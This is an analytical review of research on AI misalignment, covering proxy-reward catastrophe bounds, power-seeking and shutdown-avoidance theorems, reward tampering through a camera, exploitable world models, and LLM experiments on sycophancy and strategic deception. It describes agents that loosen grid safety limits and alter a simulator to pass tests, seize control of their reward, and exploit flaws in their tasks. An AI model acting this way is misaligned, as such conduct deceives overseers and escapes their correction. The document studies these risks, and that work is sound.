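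The other kind of ignorance concerns the goal. An agent with an uninformed reward function knows the environment exactly but pursues something unrelated to what people want. For example, a superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images would remake its surroundings to produce whatever images scored best. The best expected true reward available from such a goal is the primordial value, V̄, with standard deviation σ̄. Marklund and colleagues have in mind settings where V̄ and σ̄ are close to zero and *V*₀ is much higher. They choose a safety threshold *V*† between V̄ + σ̄/2 and *V*₀, and call performance below it catastrophic. By this definition, an agent that knows the environment exactly but has the wrong goal performs catastrophically, even though an agent that knows nothing does not.

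Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. If the agent does nothing, the company keeps the value it has now. If it acts at random, it will struggle even to get a code change accepted. But suppose it maximises a proxy based on the number of outages and whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when sensor readings cross a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It also modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. The grid now runs a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

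The coding agent doesn't need exact knowledge for this. It can read the limits in the code and only has to predict that looser limits mean fewer shutdowns. Exact knowledge could even stop it from loosening them, depending on the proxy. Suppose looser limits prevent twenty small outages a year but add a 5 percent yearly chance of one enormous blackout. A perfectly informed agent would still loosen them if the proxy counts the blackout as a single outage. But if the proxy counts the hours customers spend without power, that agent might leave the limits alone, while one that underestimated the blackout would loosen them.

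### How many bits safety takes

The main theorem gives the least information about *r*\* that the proxy must contain if the agent's expected performance is to reach the threshold:

I(*r*\*; r̂) ≥ (1 / sup *p*ₐₜₜ) × D(*V*† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy, a lower bound on the number of bits the designer has to communicate. On the right, *p*ₐₜₜ(*o*) is the expected attainability of an outcome, or the probability that a fully informed agent trying to produce it would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. "Sup" picks out the most attainable outcome. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, which measures how far apart their probabilities are and grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

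A special case in the paper shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose all outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups, and only one group, or one outcome in a million, turns out to be attainable. The designer can't know which group that will be when writing the proxy, and the agent takes the attainable outcome that the proxy ranks highest. To be safe, the designer needs the proxy to rank a good outcome highest in every group, which takes about a million times as many bits as doing so for a single group.

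The size of the bound depends heavily on the values assumed. If the threshold is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001, and the most attainable outcome has an expected attainability of one in a billion, the divergence is about 4 bits. The bound is then about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is hardly prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind, because an outcome in the coding example is a whole history of prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a safe proxy might need millions or billions of them. But the divergence grows only with the logarithm of how rare safe outcomes are. For the divergence to reach a terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of several trillion.

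The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution. Learning that one blackout is bad would then reveal nothing about a second blackout a minute later. The paper acknowledges this limitation and proves a version in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. It argues that the attainability factor stays just as large if the environment is deterministic and the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable.

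That last condition matters a great deal. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is about 63 percent, so the factor of a million shrinks to about 1.6. Broad categories such as "the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt" seem closer to this case, because at least one of the many ways to achieve them is usually open. The reward would still have to be the same throughout the category, which is also too simple. So the theorem identifies a way specification could be infeasible, but the estimate for a real grid depends on how well a designer's preferences generalise, which has little to do with the agent's world model.

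Another condition is that *r*\* is independent of the set of outcome distributions that the agent could bring about. This is compatible with a high contemporary value, even though people have shaped the world to suit themselves. The condition concerns what is possible, not what usually happens. In the special case, ordinary policies lead to good outcomes more often than chance would suggest, but the attainable outcomes as a whole are no better than any others. A competent agent with a poor proxy searches the whole set, so it loses the benefit of the ordinary policies.

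### Weakening the agent

Marklund and colleagues also give their own answer to what happens below full capability. They start from *P*₀, a distribution that chooses uniformly among the best uninformed policies. The constrained agent picks a new distribution *P* over policies to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward) − D(*P* ‖ *P*₀).

The second term penalises the agent for moving away from *P*₀, and λ sets the weight on the proxy relative to that penalty. The solution multiplies each policy's starting probability by e^(λ × its expected proxy reward) and rescales the results to add up to one. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy. At λ = 0.1, if one policy scores one point more than another, its probability relative to the other rises by about 10.5 percent.

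This result is called Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can communicate, there is a proxy within that budget and a positive λ for which the agent does better than *V*₀. The only condition is that some of the best uninformed policies might be better than others. The proof uses a proxy that adds independent noise to a scaled-down version of the true reward. As λ rises from zero, the noise at first cancels out on average, while the true-reward component shifts the agent towards better policies. The initial rate of improvement is proportional to the variance in the policies' true values.

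Suppose that 990 of 1,000 policies lead to the same ordinary outcome, worth 1, and the other ten lead to ten different strange outcomes, worth 0. The designer can't tell which policies are which, but a random choice is worth 0.99 on average. The proxy is nearly all noise, so an agent that maximises it over the eleven outcomes picks the ordinary one about one time in eleven, for an expected value of roughly 0.09. An agent with a small λ still chooses mostly among the 990, and the faint signal in the proxy makes the ordinary outcome slightly more likely than it would be under a random choice.

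This explains how the right constraint can be valuable, but the guarantee is limited. The theorem doesn't establish how large the improvement is, and in the example it can't exceed 0.01. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, but a real proxy may contain loopholes that are far from independent noise. Designers would also have to find the right λ without knowing the true reward.

The constrained agent still calculates expected proxy reward with the true ρ\*. The researchers compare the constraint to the common practices of keeping a language model close to its pretrained version and stopping training early, and they interpret both as limits on how much information the agent acquires about the environment. Early stopping may well work like that, but the theorem's constraint limits how strongly the agent optimises and leaves its world model perfect. Goldilocks' Law doesn't cover an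 agent that has a poor world model and optimises as hard as it can.

### Replacing exact knowledge with calibrated uncertainty

When Marklund and colleagues introduce the coding agent, they write that ρ\* "represents what is learned". A real coding agent learns only part of how its environment works, which raises the question of whether its beliefs could replace ρ\*. They don't make this substitution, and the check that follows is not from their paper.

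Suppose the agent has data *D*, and its beliefs are the correct averages given that data. For every policy and outcome, it assigns the probability

ρ̄(*o*|π) = E[ρ\*(*o*|π) | *D*],

and it maximises expected proxy reward using ρ̄. This is more than ordinary calibration, which the forecaster who always gives a 30 percent chance of rain also has. The agent's probabilities have to be right on average for every plan it could choose, including those it has never tried. Leaving aside technicalities about whether a best policy exists, the proof goes through with ρ̄ in place of ρ\* under these conditions:

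- Given *D*, the environment is independent of both *r*\* and r̂. Anything the agent hasn't learned must be unrelated to what people want and to the proxy.
- Given *r*\*, the proxy is independent of *D*. This holds if the designer fixes the proxy without seeing the data.
- The true reward is independent of the set of outcome distributions that the agent believes it can bring about.
- True rewards are independent and identically distributed across outcomes, as in the original theorem.

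The first condition makes the chosen policy's expected true value the same whether one calculates it from ρ̄ or ρ\*. The contemporary value doesn't change, for the same reason. The primordial value doesn't change either, because under the last two conditions it is the average reward of an outcome picked without regard to what people want. Attainability can only fall or stay the same, since an agent unsure of its environment can't choose the best policy for each possibility separately. The lower bound on the number of bits is therefore at least as high as before, so uncertainty doesn't make the agent any safer under these conditions.

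The first condition is very demanding, though. An agent could satisfy it while unsure about next month's rainfall, because the weather doesn't depend on what people want, but probably not while unsure whether the grid has a second, independent set of breakers. People install breakers because they dislike blackouts, so someone who knew how strong that dislike is would think hidden breakers more likely than the agent does. The agent's plan would then do less harm than the theorem predicts. A plan could also do more harm than predicted, because people come to depend on arrangements that the agent knows nothing about.

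The problem extends beyond breakers. The contemporary value exceeds the primordial value only because the world tends to turn ordinary behaviour into outcomes that people like. For the first condition to hold, the agent must have learned everything that produces this tendency. If it had no data, the condition would make the environment independent of *r*\*, the two baselines would coincide, and no threshold could fit between them. So the theorem requires thorough knowledge of how people have arranged the world, but not exact knowledge of the weather or anything else unrelated to human preferences. The knowledge it requires may be the harder kind to learn.

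### A revised definition of catastrophe

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues drop the assumption that the agent knows its environment exactly. The agent's policy may depend on the environment and the true reward in any way, and the agent needn't maximise anything. The probabilities in the definition express the uncertainty of the designer or a third party. The researchers keep the agent's beliefs out of the definition because those beliefs are part of what they want to evaluate.

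They also abandon the primordial value. They now call it problematic to define catastrophe by what a maximally competent agent with an unrelated goal would do, because that depends on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. The replacement is the lower reference point described earlier, the orthogonal value *V*^⊥, calculated for the simplest course of events that is independent of *r*\*. With *V*^∅ for the baseline value, performance *V* is η-catastrophic if

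*V* ≤ η*V*^⊥ + (1 − η)*V*^∅,

where η runs from 0 to 1. In their worked example, a state moves around a 48-by-48 grid that contains one especially good location and one especially bad one. Past human effort has brought the state near the good location, and continued effort would bring it nearer. The baseline value comes to about 7.8, of which 4.1 reflects the favourable starting point, and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent with an expected value of 3.9 would therefore be 0.5-catastrophic, whether it got there by brilliant planning or by blundering.

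The new definition applies to mistaken agents as easily as to perfect ones, but it doesn't come with a new version of the theorem about bits. Marklund and colleagues also note that in some environments random actions could make the world radically worse. The earlier paper's claim that risk comes from competence therefore depends on blundering being mostly harmless in the agent's environment.

### Theorems about power

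Other theorems are about power instead of proxies. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues studied agents that act optimally in a fully known environment. Skalse and colleagues summarise the result as a proof that optimal policies tend to seek power in most environments and for most reward functions. Power roughly means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and an agent seeks it by keeping its options open.

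The argument works by counting reward functions. Suppose a robot can go through a left-hand door and be shut down, or through a right-hand door into a hall with three rooms, any of which it can stay in forever. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to shutdown and the three rooms, and in 18 of them one of the rooms gets the 4. A patient robot that knows the layout therefore avoids shutdown under three quarters of these reward functions. The theorems extend this reasoning to environments where one choice gives the agent copies of all the options that another choice gives, plus additional ones.

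The robot's knowledge matters even in this tiny example. Suppose it knows that there are three rooms but not how to get to any particular one, so it ends up in each with equal probability. It now compares the reward for shutdown with the average reward of the three rooms. The average is higher if shutdown is worth 1 or 2 and lower if shutdown is worth 3 or 4. The robot therefore avoids shutdown in exactly half of the cases, and the tendency disappears because extra options are valuable only to an agent that can choose between them.

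Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (2022). A decision-maker is retargetable, roughly, if changing some parameter, such as its reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Turner and Tadepalli prove that such decision-makers tend towards the larger set for most settings of the parameter, and they apply this result to choice rules that are far from optimal. In the robot example, if the robot considers just two of the four outcomes, picked at random, and takes the better one, it still ends up shut down only a quarter of the time, averaged over the 24 reward functions. The robot searches badly but can still reach whichever outcome it picks. Poor optimisation weakens the tendency much less than ignorance of which actions lead where.

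In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the leading theorems fall well short of showing that artificial agents are likely to seek power in a way that would disempower humanity. In the example, the robot that chooses the hall over the shutdown door keeps three rooms available, and nobody loses anything. To disempower people, it would have to value power enough to take it from others, and it would have to succeed. Skalse and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet rigorously established Bostrom's claim that power-seeking makes even slight misspecification potentially catastrophic.

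Another difficulty with counting reward functions is that developers don't choose them at random. An objective with a small mistake is usually close to the intended one, whereas many of the 18 reward functions that favour a room resemble nothing a developer would write. If the intended objective gives shutdown a 4 and every room a 1, a small error won't change the agent's choice of shutdown.

The best reply is that the theorems support one step of a longer argument, and the other steps need separate support, as they do in Carlsmith's six-premise argument. The theorems show that a system can avoid shutdown without having a strange or malicious goal, so developers need a positive reason to expect it to accept being switched off. The 2022 theorem adds that imperfect optimisation alone is not such a reason. Developers can try to provide one by training systems to accept shutdown, but counting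 reward functions can't establish whether that training works, because the answer depends on the particular system.

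## Theorems about agents that are uncertain or mistaken

Turner and Tadepalli's 2022 theorem covers agents that search badly, but it still assumes they know what their actions lead to. Other researchers have modeled agents that are ignorant or mistaken about the world. Some of these agents misbehave partly because they are uncertain, and others make mistakes that spoil their own plans.

### What the reward refers to

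Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. The agent starts in an unknown environment, so it has to learn both how the world responds to its actions and what increases its reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites this work on reward tampering.

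Their main example is a box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly reports how good the state of the world is. A camera points at the display, a program reads the number, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The designers hope that the agent will improve the world so that the number rises. But two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen so far:

- the box hypothesis, that the reward equals the number on the box;
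- the camera hypothesis, that the reward equals whatever number the camera sees.

The hypotheses make the same predictions as long as the camera has a clear view of the box. They differ if the agent holds a card with a "1" on it in front of the lens. Under the box hypothesis the reward stays the same, because the box still displays the same number, while under the camera hypothesis the reward jumps to 1. The agent can settle the question by trying it, and since the reward comes through the camera, the card will raise the reward to 1. The box is always right, so the designers have measured the correct thing, but the agent can alter what the camera relays.

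If a guard watches the camera and sends a reward of 0 whenever a card appears, the agent can replace the camera hypothesis with one about a later step in the process, such as that the reward equals the number the guard lets through. Cohen and colleagues argue that no observation can refute the hypothesis that sending the reward was itself what satisfied people, because every reward the agent receives was sent by something.

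A rough calculation, not taken from the paper, shows that the agent needs little suspicion to try the card when many steps remain. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left and earns 0.6 a step by working as intended. Trying the card takes one step, and the agent earns nothing in that step if the box hypothesis is right. If the camera hypothesis is right, the agent earns 1 a step with the card, a total gain of 400. So the trial is worth making if the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability above about 0.15 percent. With ten steps left the threshold is about 13 percent, and with one step left it is 60 percent.

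An agent with a perfect world model would skip the trial and reach for the card straight away, because it would already know that its reward comes through the camera. An agent that was certain of the box hypothesis would leave the camera alone, and its error would protect the designers. For an agent between these extremes, uncertainty is part of the motive for testing whether the card works, even if the agent has behaved well so far. This part of the argument therefore does not require a perfect world model.

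### From the card to catastrophe

The full argument uses six assumptions, paraphrased here:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a person would.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It probably has no strong built-in bias towards the box hypothesis and against the camera hypothesis.
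4. A trial that tells the two apart costs little, whichever is true.
5. If nobody can conceive of a theoretical argument that rules out some achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a suboptimal one in a game, if winning is possible.

This is an argument from stated premises and not a theorem in the strict sense, because it uses "probably" so often. Assumptions 1 to 4 give the agent its motive, and 5 and 6 give it the means. People could take the card away, so an agent that wants high reward for a very long time has a reason to stop them. It can also always make its position slightly more secure by using more energy and materials, which people need too. Cohen and Hutter concluded in an article for The Decoder that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be incompatible with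 humanity's survival.

The last two assumptions require much of the knowledge that the first four didn't. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary for general readers, compares stopping such an agent to beating AlphaGo at Go. But AlphaGo had the exact rules of Go and could practise against itself as often as its developers wanted. An agent trying to seize permanent control of its reward would have only partly learned the rules of its world, and it may get only one attempt. Cohen himself doesn't expect human-level AI to threaten humanity's existence, except by helping to build something more advanced.

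The most common objection is that reinforcement learning needn't produce an agent that wants reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before the reward, and the resulting system might care about something else. One critic compares such a system to a monk who suspects that narcotics would feel better than any meditation. He can form this hypothesis, which satisfies the first of the six assumptions, but he declines to test it because he expects that the drugs would change what he cares about.

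Hear This Idea's interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* also covers whether these systems really optimise reward. Cohen has replied to critics elsewhere that the argument applies to any agent that refines its idea of success according to the reward it observes and then pursues success, whatever its deeper reasons. This is a good reply for agents that behave this way, but whether training produces them is an empirical question that the argument can't settle. Some of the critics add that an agent with quite different goals might still want to control its training process, to stop anyone from changing those goals. Its reason for intervening would then have nothing to do with the card.

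The critic who made the comparison with the monk accepted that advanced agents may interfere with their reward but could not see how catastrophe followed from the six assumptions alone. Whether it follows depends on how much the agent values the last small increase in security. An agent that stopped once its card was 99 percent safe might do little damage. Similarly, a robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does far less harm if it stops just short of the highest proxy score.

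Designers could also change the agent. Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to do this and raise concerns about each. A myopic agent, which cares only about rewards in the near future, has less reason to run the trial, as the ten-step calculation shows. A risk-averse agent gives extra weight to hypotheses on which its plan turns out badly. The card is worthless if the box hypothesis is true, so a sufficiently cautious agent that is uncertain about that hypothesis might never try the card.

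### A wrong model of the world

The agent with the camera is unsure what its reward refers to. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* deals with an agent that knows its reward function exactly but has the wrong transition model. Write *J*(π) for the value of a policy π in the real environment and *Ĵ*(π) for its value according to the agent's model. The environment and the model are exploitable if the available set contains policies π and π′ such that

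*J*(π) > *J*(π′) and *Ĵ*(π) < *Ĵ*(π′).

This definition takes the definition of hackable reward functions and replaces the two rewards with two transition models. The main theorem is also similar. If the set of policies contains an open set, any two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This still holds if the agent considers only policies that score close to the best, or only policies that hardly ever act at random.

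The researchers could not simply reuse the proof for reward functions, because changing a transition probability also alters which states the agent reaches later, whereas doubling a reward just doubles its contribution to a policy's value. They looked at small changes to a policy instead. If a small change raises the policy's value in the real environment but lowers it in the model, the model ranks the old and new policies in the wrong order. Such changes can be ruled out only if the direction of steepest improvement is the same in the environment and the model at every policy, and in that case both rank all policies identically.

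The theorem shows that a wrongly ranked pair of policies exists, but the agent may never choose either of them. Suppose a delivery robot can make a morning trip and an afternoon trip each day, carrying one parcel each time, and earns a reward of 1 for each parcel it delivers. In reality the morning trip always succeeds and the afternoon trip succeeds half the time, but the robot's model swaps these success rates. A policy that skips 1 percent of afternoon trips is actually worth 1.495 a day, and one that skips 1 percent of morning trips is worth 1.49. The robot's model ranks them in the opposite order. This makes no difference to what the robot does, because it makes both trips every day, which is the best policy in reality as well as in its model.

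The error starts to matter if the battery lasts for only one trip. The robot then chooses the afternoon and earns an average of 0.5 a day instead of 1, so it fails by its own objective. Game-playing agents that learn inside simulated worlds have made the same kind of mistake. Specification-gaming arguments usually depend on the agent succeeding on its proxy at everyone else's expense, and model exploitation makes that success less likely.

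A mistaken agent can look from the outside like one with the wrong goal. The researchers prove that whenever an agent ranks two policies wrongly, the policy it prefers is better under some other reward function. They construct this function by rewarding each action according to how much more often the preferred policy takes it than the other policy does. For the delivery robot, this would mean rewarding afternoon trips and penalizing morning ones. Someone who saw only the robot's choice couldn't tell whether it was wrong about the traffic or had a goal that favored afternoons. But the resemblance holds for only one pair of policies at a time, and it ends once the robot learns the true success rates. A mistaken robot would then switch to mornings, while one with a goal that favored afternoons would not.

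The reduction doesn't work in the other direction, because some wrong goals have no equivalent among wrong beliefs. Suppose one reward function rewards pressing a red button and another rewards pressing a blue one. The pair is hackable, but an agent rewarded for pressing red will press it whatever it believes about the consequences, so no error in its world model could make it prefer blue.

With a finite set of policies, designers can usually find an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward. The researchers found that this guarantee does not extend to world models. Their counterexample has three policies: one earns the full reward in every state, one earns nothing, and one falls in between. Every possible world model ranks these policies correctly, so the guarantee fails here only because no error in the world model can change the ranking.

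### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals are unavoidable and mostly harmless, the researchers also define a version with a tolerance. Two models are ε-exploitable if they disagree about some pair of policies by more than ε in each direction. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, so ε = 1 corresponds to the most that an agent could earn in a single step. The model error δ is the largest difference between the two models' probabilities for any set of next states, taken over every state and action. The pair is certain to stay within the tolerance if the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) for discount factor γ, is no longer than

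*H*(ε, δ) = ½ × [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

With ε = 1 this reduces to 1 + 1/√δ.

| Model error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Tolerance as a share of the most the agent could earn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 1% |
| 0.000001 | 1,001 | 0.1% |

A hundredfold improvement in accuracy therefore makes the safe horizon only about ten times longer. The paper's proof that the bound is tight uses an agent with two buttons. One is harmless, and each press of the other has a probability δ of ending all future reward. The agent's model swaps the two. With an error of 0.01 and a horizon of 11, the harmless button is worth 11 and the other is worth 10. With the same error and a horizon of 101, they are worth 101 and 50.5, so the agent loses half the reward it could have had.

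A fixed tolerance of 1 becomes relatively stricter as the horizon grows, as the last column of the table shows. Solving the same equation for a tolerance of 10 percent of the maximum gives a horizon of about 12 when the error is 0.01, but about 1,112 when it is 0.0001. So for someone who worries about proportional losses, the horizon grows almost in line with accuracy. (This variation isn't in the paper.)

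"Safe" here means safe from errors in the world model. The bound in the proof implies that, within the safe horizon, the agent's chosen policy scores at most 2ε below the best available proxy score. If the proxy is misspecified, such an agent behaves much like the perfectly informed agents of the earlier theorems, so the formula gives one condition under which assuming exact knowledge does little to weaken the argument. Extending the safe horizon of an agent with a bad objective therefore makes it better at pursuing that objective.

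An agent may still plan well beyond the safe horizon, but this isn't guaranteed. The guarantee is hard to use for a real system because δ depends on the single worst state and action. An agent that is accurate almost everywhere but completely wrong about one obscure situation has an error of 1 and a safe horizon of 2, even if it would never encounter that situation. How much an agent can do within the horizon also depends on the length of a step. Eleven keystrokes take little time, but eleven steps like "gain access to the server" may be enough for an elaborate plan. Predictions about large steps are usually less accurate, though, so an agent can't plan further ahead just by describing its plans in larger steps.

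### Mistakes that experience confirms

An agent with wrong probabilities usually improves them with experience, but an agent with a misspecified model cannot learn the truth, because none of the hypotheses it considers is correct. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) use Berk–Nash rationalizability, a framework developed by the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo, to study what such an agent does after it has learned all it can. They claim to refute the perfect-world-model assumption.

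The framework describes a loop in which the agent's behaviour determines what data it sees, the agent adopts whichever of its hypotheses best fits the data, and it then does what seems best under that hypothesis. An action is an equilibrium if the data it produces lead the agent to keep choosing it. For example, a shopkeeper who believes that customers come only for the music will play it all day, get customers, and never find out that they would come without it. Rationalizability is broader and covers any action that can persist in the long run, including as part of a cycle in which the agent keeps changing its mind.

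Their first application is sycophancy, or agreeing with users who are wrong. The agent wants approval and can either agree with the user or correct them. In its misspecified model, which has a single parameter θ, agreement wins approval with probability θ and correction wins it with probability 1 − θ. The agent therefore can't represent users who like both responses, or neither. The table gives some examples.

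| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Agent with a correct model | Agent with the single dial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | Agrees | Agrees |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Corrects | Corrects |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | Corrects | Either, depending on how it starts |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | Agrees | Either, depending on how it starts |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | Corrects | Alternates |

In the third row, an agent that always agrees with users wins approval 60 percent of the time and infers that correcting them would earn approval only 40 percent of the time, so it never discovers the better response. An agent that starts by correcting users wins approval 80 percent of the time and has no reason to stop. In the last row, the agent usually fails whichever response it chooses, so the other response always looks better.

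Xu and colleagues emphasise that the misspecified agent is certain to be honest only if users approve of corrections more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time. An agent with a correct model is certain to be honest whenever correcting wins more approval than agreeing. If every combination of the two approval rates is equally likely, misspecification reduces the share in which honesty is certain from a half to a quarter, and the share in which sycophancy is certain falls by the same amount. In the fourth row, users prefer flattery, and an agent with a correct model always supplies it, while the misspecified agent may stay honest because it underestimates how often users would approve of flattery. The same mathematics applies to hallucination, with fluent falsehoods in place of agreement.

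The second application is strategic deception. An honest action pays a certain amount *V*_H, and a deceptive one pays more, *V*_S, if it succeeds and less, *V*_F, if someone detects it. Deception looks worthwhile to the agent if it puts the risk of detection below

(*V*_S − *V*_H) / (*V*_S − *V*_F).

Here the agent's beliefs about the risk can't leave a fixed range. If the whole range lies below the threshold, the agent deceives forever, however often it fails. If the whole range lies above the threshold, it never deceives. If the range includes the threshold and the true risk is high, honesty is a fragile equilibrium, because an honest agent collects no evidence about detection and so would see nothing to contradict a more optimistic belief.

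### Six language models under fixed beliefs

Xu and colleagues tested both predictions on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Qwen3-235B-A22B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano, which they count as six model families. They report more than 30,000 trials and 1.5 million interactions. They did not retrain the models. Each prompt contained the last ten interactions and their rewards, which they treated as the data from which the model updates its beliefs.

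In the sycophancy experiment, a user said something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct them, aiming to maximise a "user satisfaction score". The researchers tried a ten-by-ten grid of approval rates for the two responses, with ten runs of 50 steps at each point, and measured behaviour over roughly the last fifth of each run. The results broadly matched the predictions. The median rate of sycophancy was near zero when only correction had a high approval rate, and the models nearly always agreed when only agreement did. When both rates were high, final behaviour varied widely between runs. The models switched between responses most often when both rates were low.

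The match is weaker evidence than it appears that the model treats honesty and agreement as opposites. A model that repeats whatever has just won approval, and switches after a few failures, would produce much the same pattern without doing so. An agent with a good set of hypotheses can also settle on the worse option if it never tries the better one. The theory compares the agent with one that already knows the approval rates, so the comparison does not separate the effect of a misspecified model from that of too little exploration.

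In the deception experiment, models chose between reporting a security flaw for 10 points and exploiting it for 100 points, with a loss of 100 if the system caught them. Exploiting the flaw has the higher expected score when the risk of detection is below a threshold of 0.45. The researchers varied the real risk from 0 to 1 in eleven steps and gave the models one of three descriptions of themselves.

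- Overconfident models exploited the flaw nearly every time, even as detection approached certainty.
- Pessimistic models almost never did so, even when there was no risk at all.
- Conflicted models, which had to keep their estimate between 10 and 60 percent, exploited it less as the risk rose but often did not stop above the threshold.

The prompts explain much of this. The prompt for the overconfident models stated that they put the risk below 10 percent and "rarely update this belief, even after failures", so these models may have been following instructions rather than learning from data that their beliefs distorted. The pessimistic prompt also called safety the model's "highest priority", which changes the goal as well as the belief. The prompt held only ten interactions, so a conflicted model that had been honest for ten steps had no record of ever having been caught.

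The work does undermine safety guarantees based on equilibrium arguments, which find the best response to the real rewards and assume that the agent has correct beliefs and will settle on that response. Rewarding honesty more than dishonesty is not enough if the agent can't believe that this is so. But specification-gaming arguments don't need the agent's beliefs to be correct in this sense, and several of these results suggest that better knowledge could make matters worse. For example, an accurate agent would exploit the security flaw whenever the real risk was below 45 percent, while a pessimistic one wouldn't.

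The two experiments and the theory behind them do not model catastrophe. The agent has two actions, the worst outcome is a bad score, and it faces the same choice repeatedly. The overconfident agent keeps deceiving even though this lowers its score, a failure that is easy to notice. If a plan could succeed only once, the agent would have no repeated trials to learn from, so its starting beliefs would matter even more, and the framework does not predict what those would be.

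Xu and colleagues propose designing agents whose beliefs can't become optimistic enough to justify deception. But how pessimistic an agent must be depends on the payoffs. If successful exploitation paid 10,000 points instead of 100, the threshold would rise from 0.45 to about 0.99. An agent that put the risk at 0.95 would then expect about 405 points from exploiting the flaw and 10 from reporting it. Pessimism that prevents deception when the payoff is small may therefore fail when the payoff is large, which is the case that matters most to arguments about catastrophe.

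### Two gaps

These results involve two separate gaps: between the proxy and the true objective, and between the agent's model and the world. If one measures them on the same scale, they add up exactly:

(expected score − true value) = (expected score − actual score) + (actual score − true value).

The first term on the right comes from errors in the world model, and the second from errors in the objective. Either can be negative, so they can reinforce each other or cancel out.

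Suppose a greenhouse owner wants the temperature to be 20 °C overnight, and the owner's loss is the square of the difference between the actual temperature and 20 °C. A controller sets the heater once at dusk and can't adjust it later. Its score is minus the square of the difference between the actual temperature and its own target, so it always expects a score of 0.

| Controller's target | Its belief about the heater | Real temperature | Model gap | Proxy gap | Owner's loss |
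|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | Correct | 20 °C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 23 °C | Correct | 23 °C | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 °C | 3 degrees too weak | 23 °C | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 23 °C | 3 degrees too weak | 26 °C | 9 | 27 | 36 |
| 23 °C | 3 degrees too strong | 20 °C | 9 | −9 | 0 |

Each error alone leaves the owner 9 worse off. Together they leave the owner 36 worse off if they push in the same direction, and no worse off if they push in opposite directions. For example, the errors cancel out in the fourth row of the sycophancy table, where users reward flattery but the agent stays honest because it doesn't realise this.

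The two gaps also differ in that only the model gap shows up in the score. A controller with a wrong belief about the heater scores −9 where it expected 0, while a controller with a correct belief and the wrong target gets a perfect score. Developers who work to improve the score will therefore tend to close the model gap and leave the proxy gap open. Closing the model gap improves the score in both the fourth row and the last, but it cuts the owner's loss from 36 to 9 in the fourth and raises it from 0 to 9 in the last.

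## Experiments on small learning agents

The greenhouse controller picks a setting based on its model of the heater. Many learning systems have no such model, because training only strengthens whatever behaviour has scored well. Others get noisy measurements of the world, or learn a simulator and practise inside it. Researchers have trained agents of all these kinds and found them exploiting flaws in their objectives, environments or simulators.

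### Loopholes without a world model

An evolutionary search generates variants of a design, tests them, keeps the highest-scoring ones and varies those again, without predicting anything. In an older case from Lehman and colleagues' 2020 collection of surprising results, such a search produced a six-legged robot that flipped upside down and moved quickly without its feet touching the ground.

Dharna and colleagues describe a similar result with a simulated humanoid in their 2026 survey, a sequel to that collection. Batra and colleagues wanted to find many ways of walking, covering every possible proportion of time that each foot spends on the ground. They removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the humanoid's torso drops below a certain height, which keeps it from wasting time thrashing on the floor. They had assumed that the humanoid couldn't move forward without using its feet, but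 it fell over and pushed itself along on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air.

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a 2019 benchmark based on the strategy game StarCraft II, had two loopholes. Each fighter in a team is a separate learning agent, and the designers rewarded the team for damage to the enemy's health or shields. Some enemies regrow their shields. Killing such an enemy with 100 health points and 50 shield points straight away earns 150, but letting its shield regrow ten times first earns 650. The agents learned to hold back and let the shields regrow. In other runs, without the rewards for damage, they learned to run out of the area in which the benchmark controlled them. StarCraft's built-in computer player then took over their army and fought the battle competently. The agents didn't need to know that this player existed, because training made leaving the area more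 common simply by rewarding the wins that followed.

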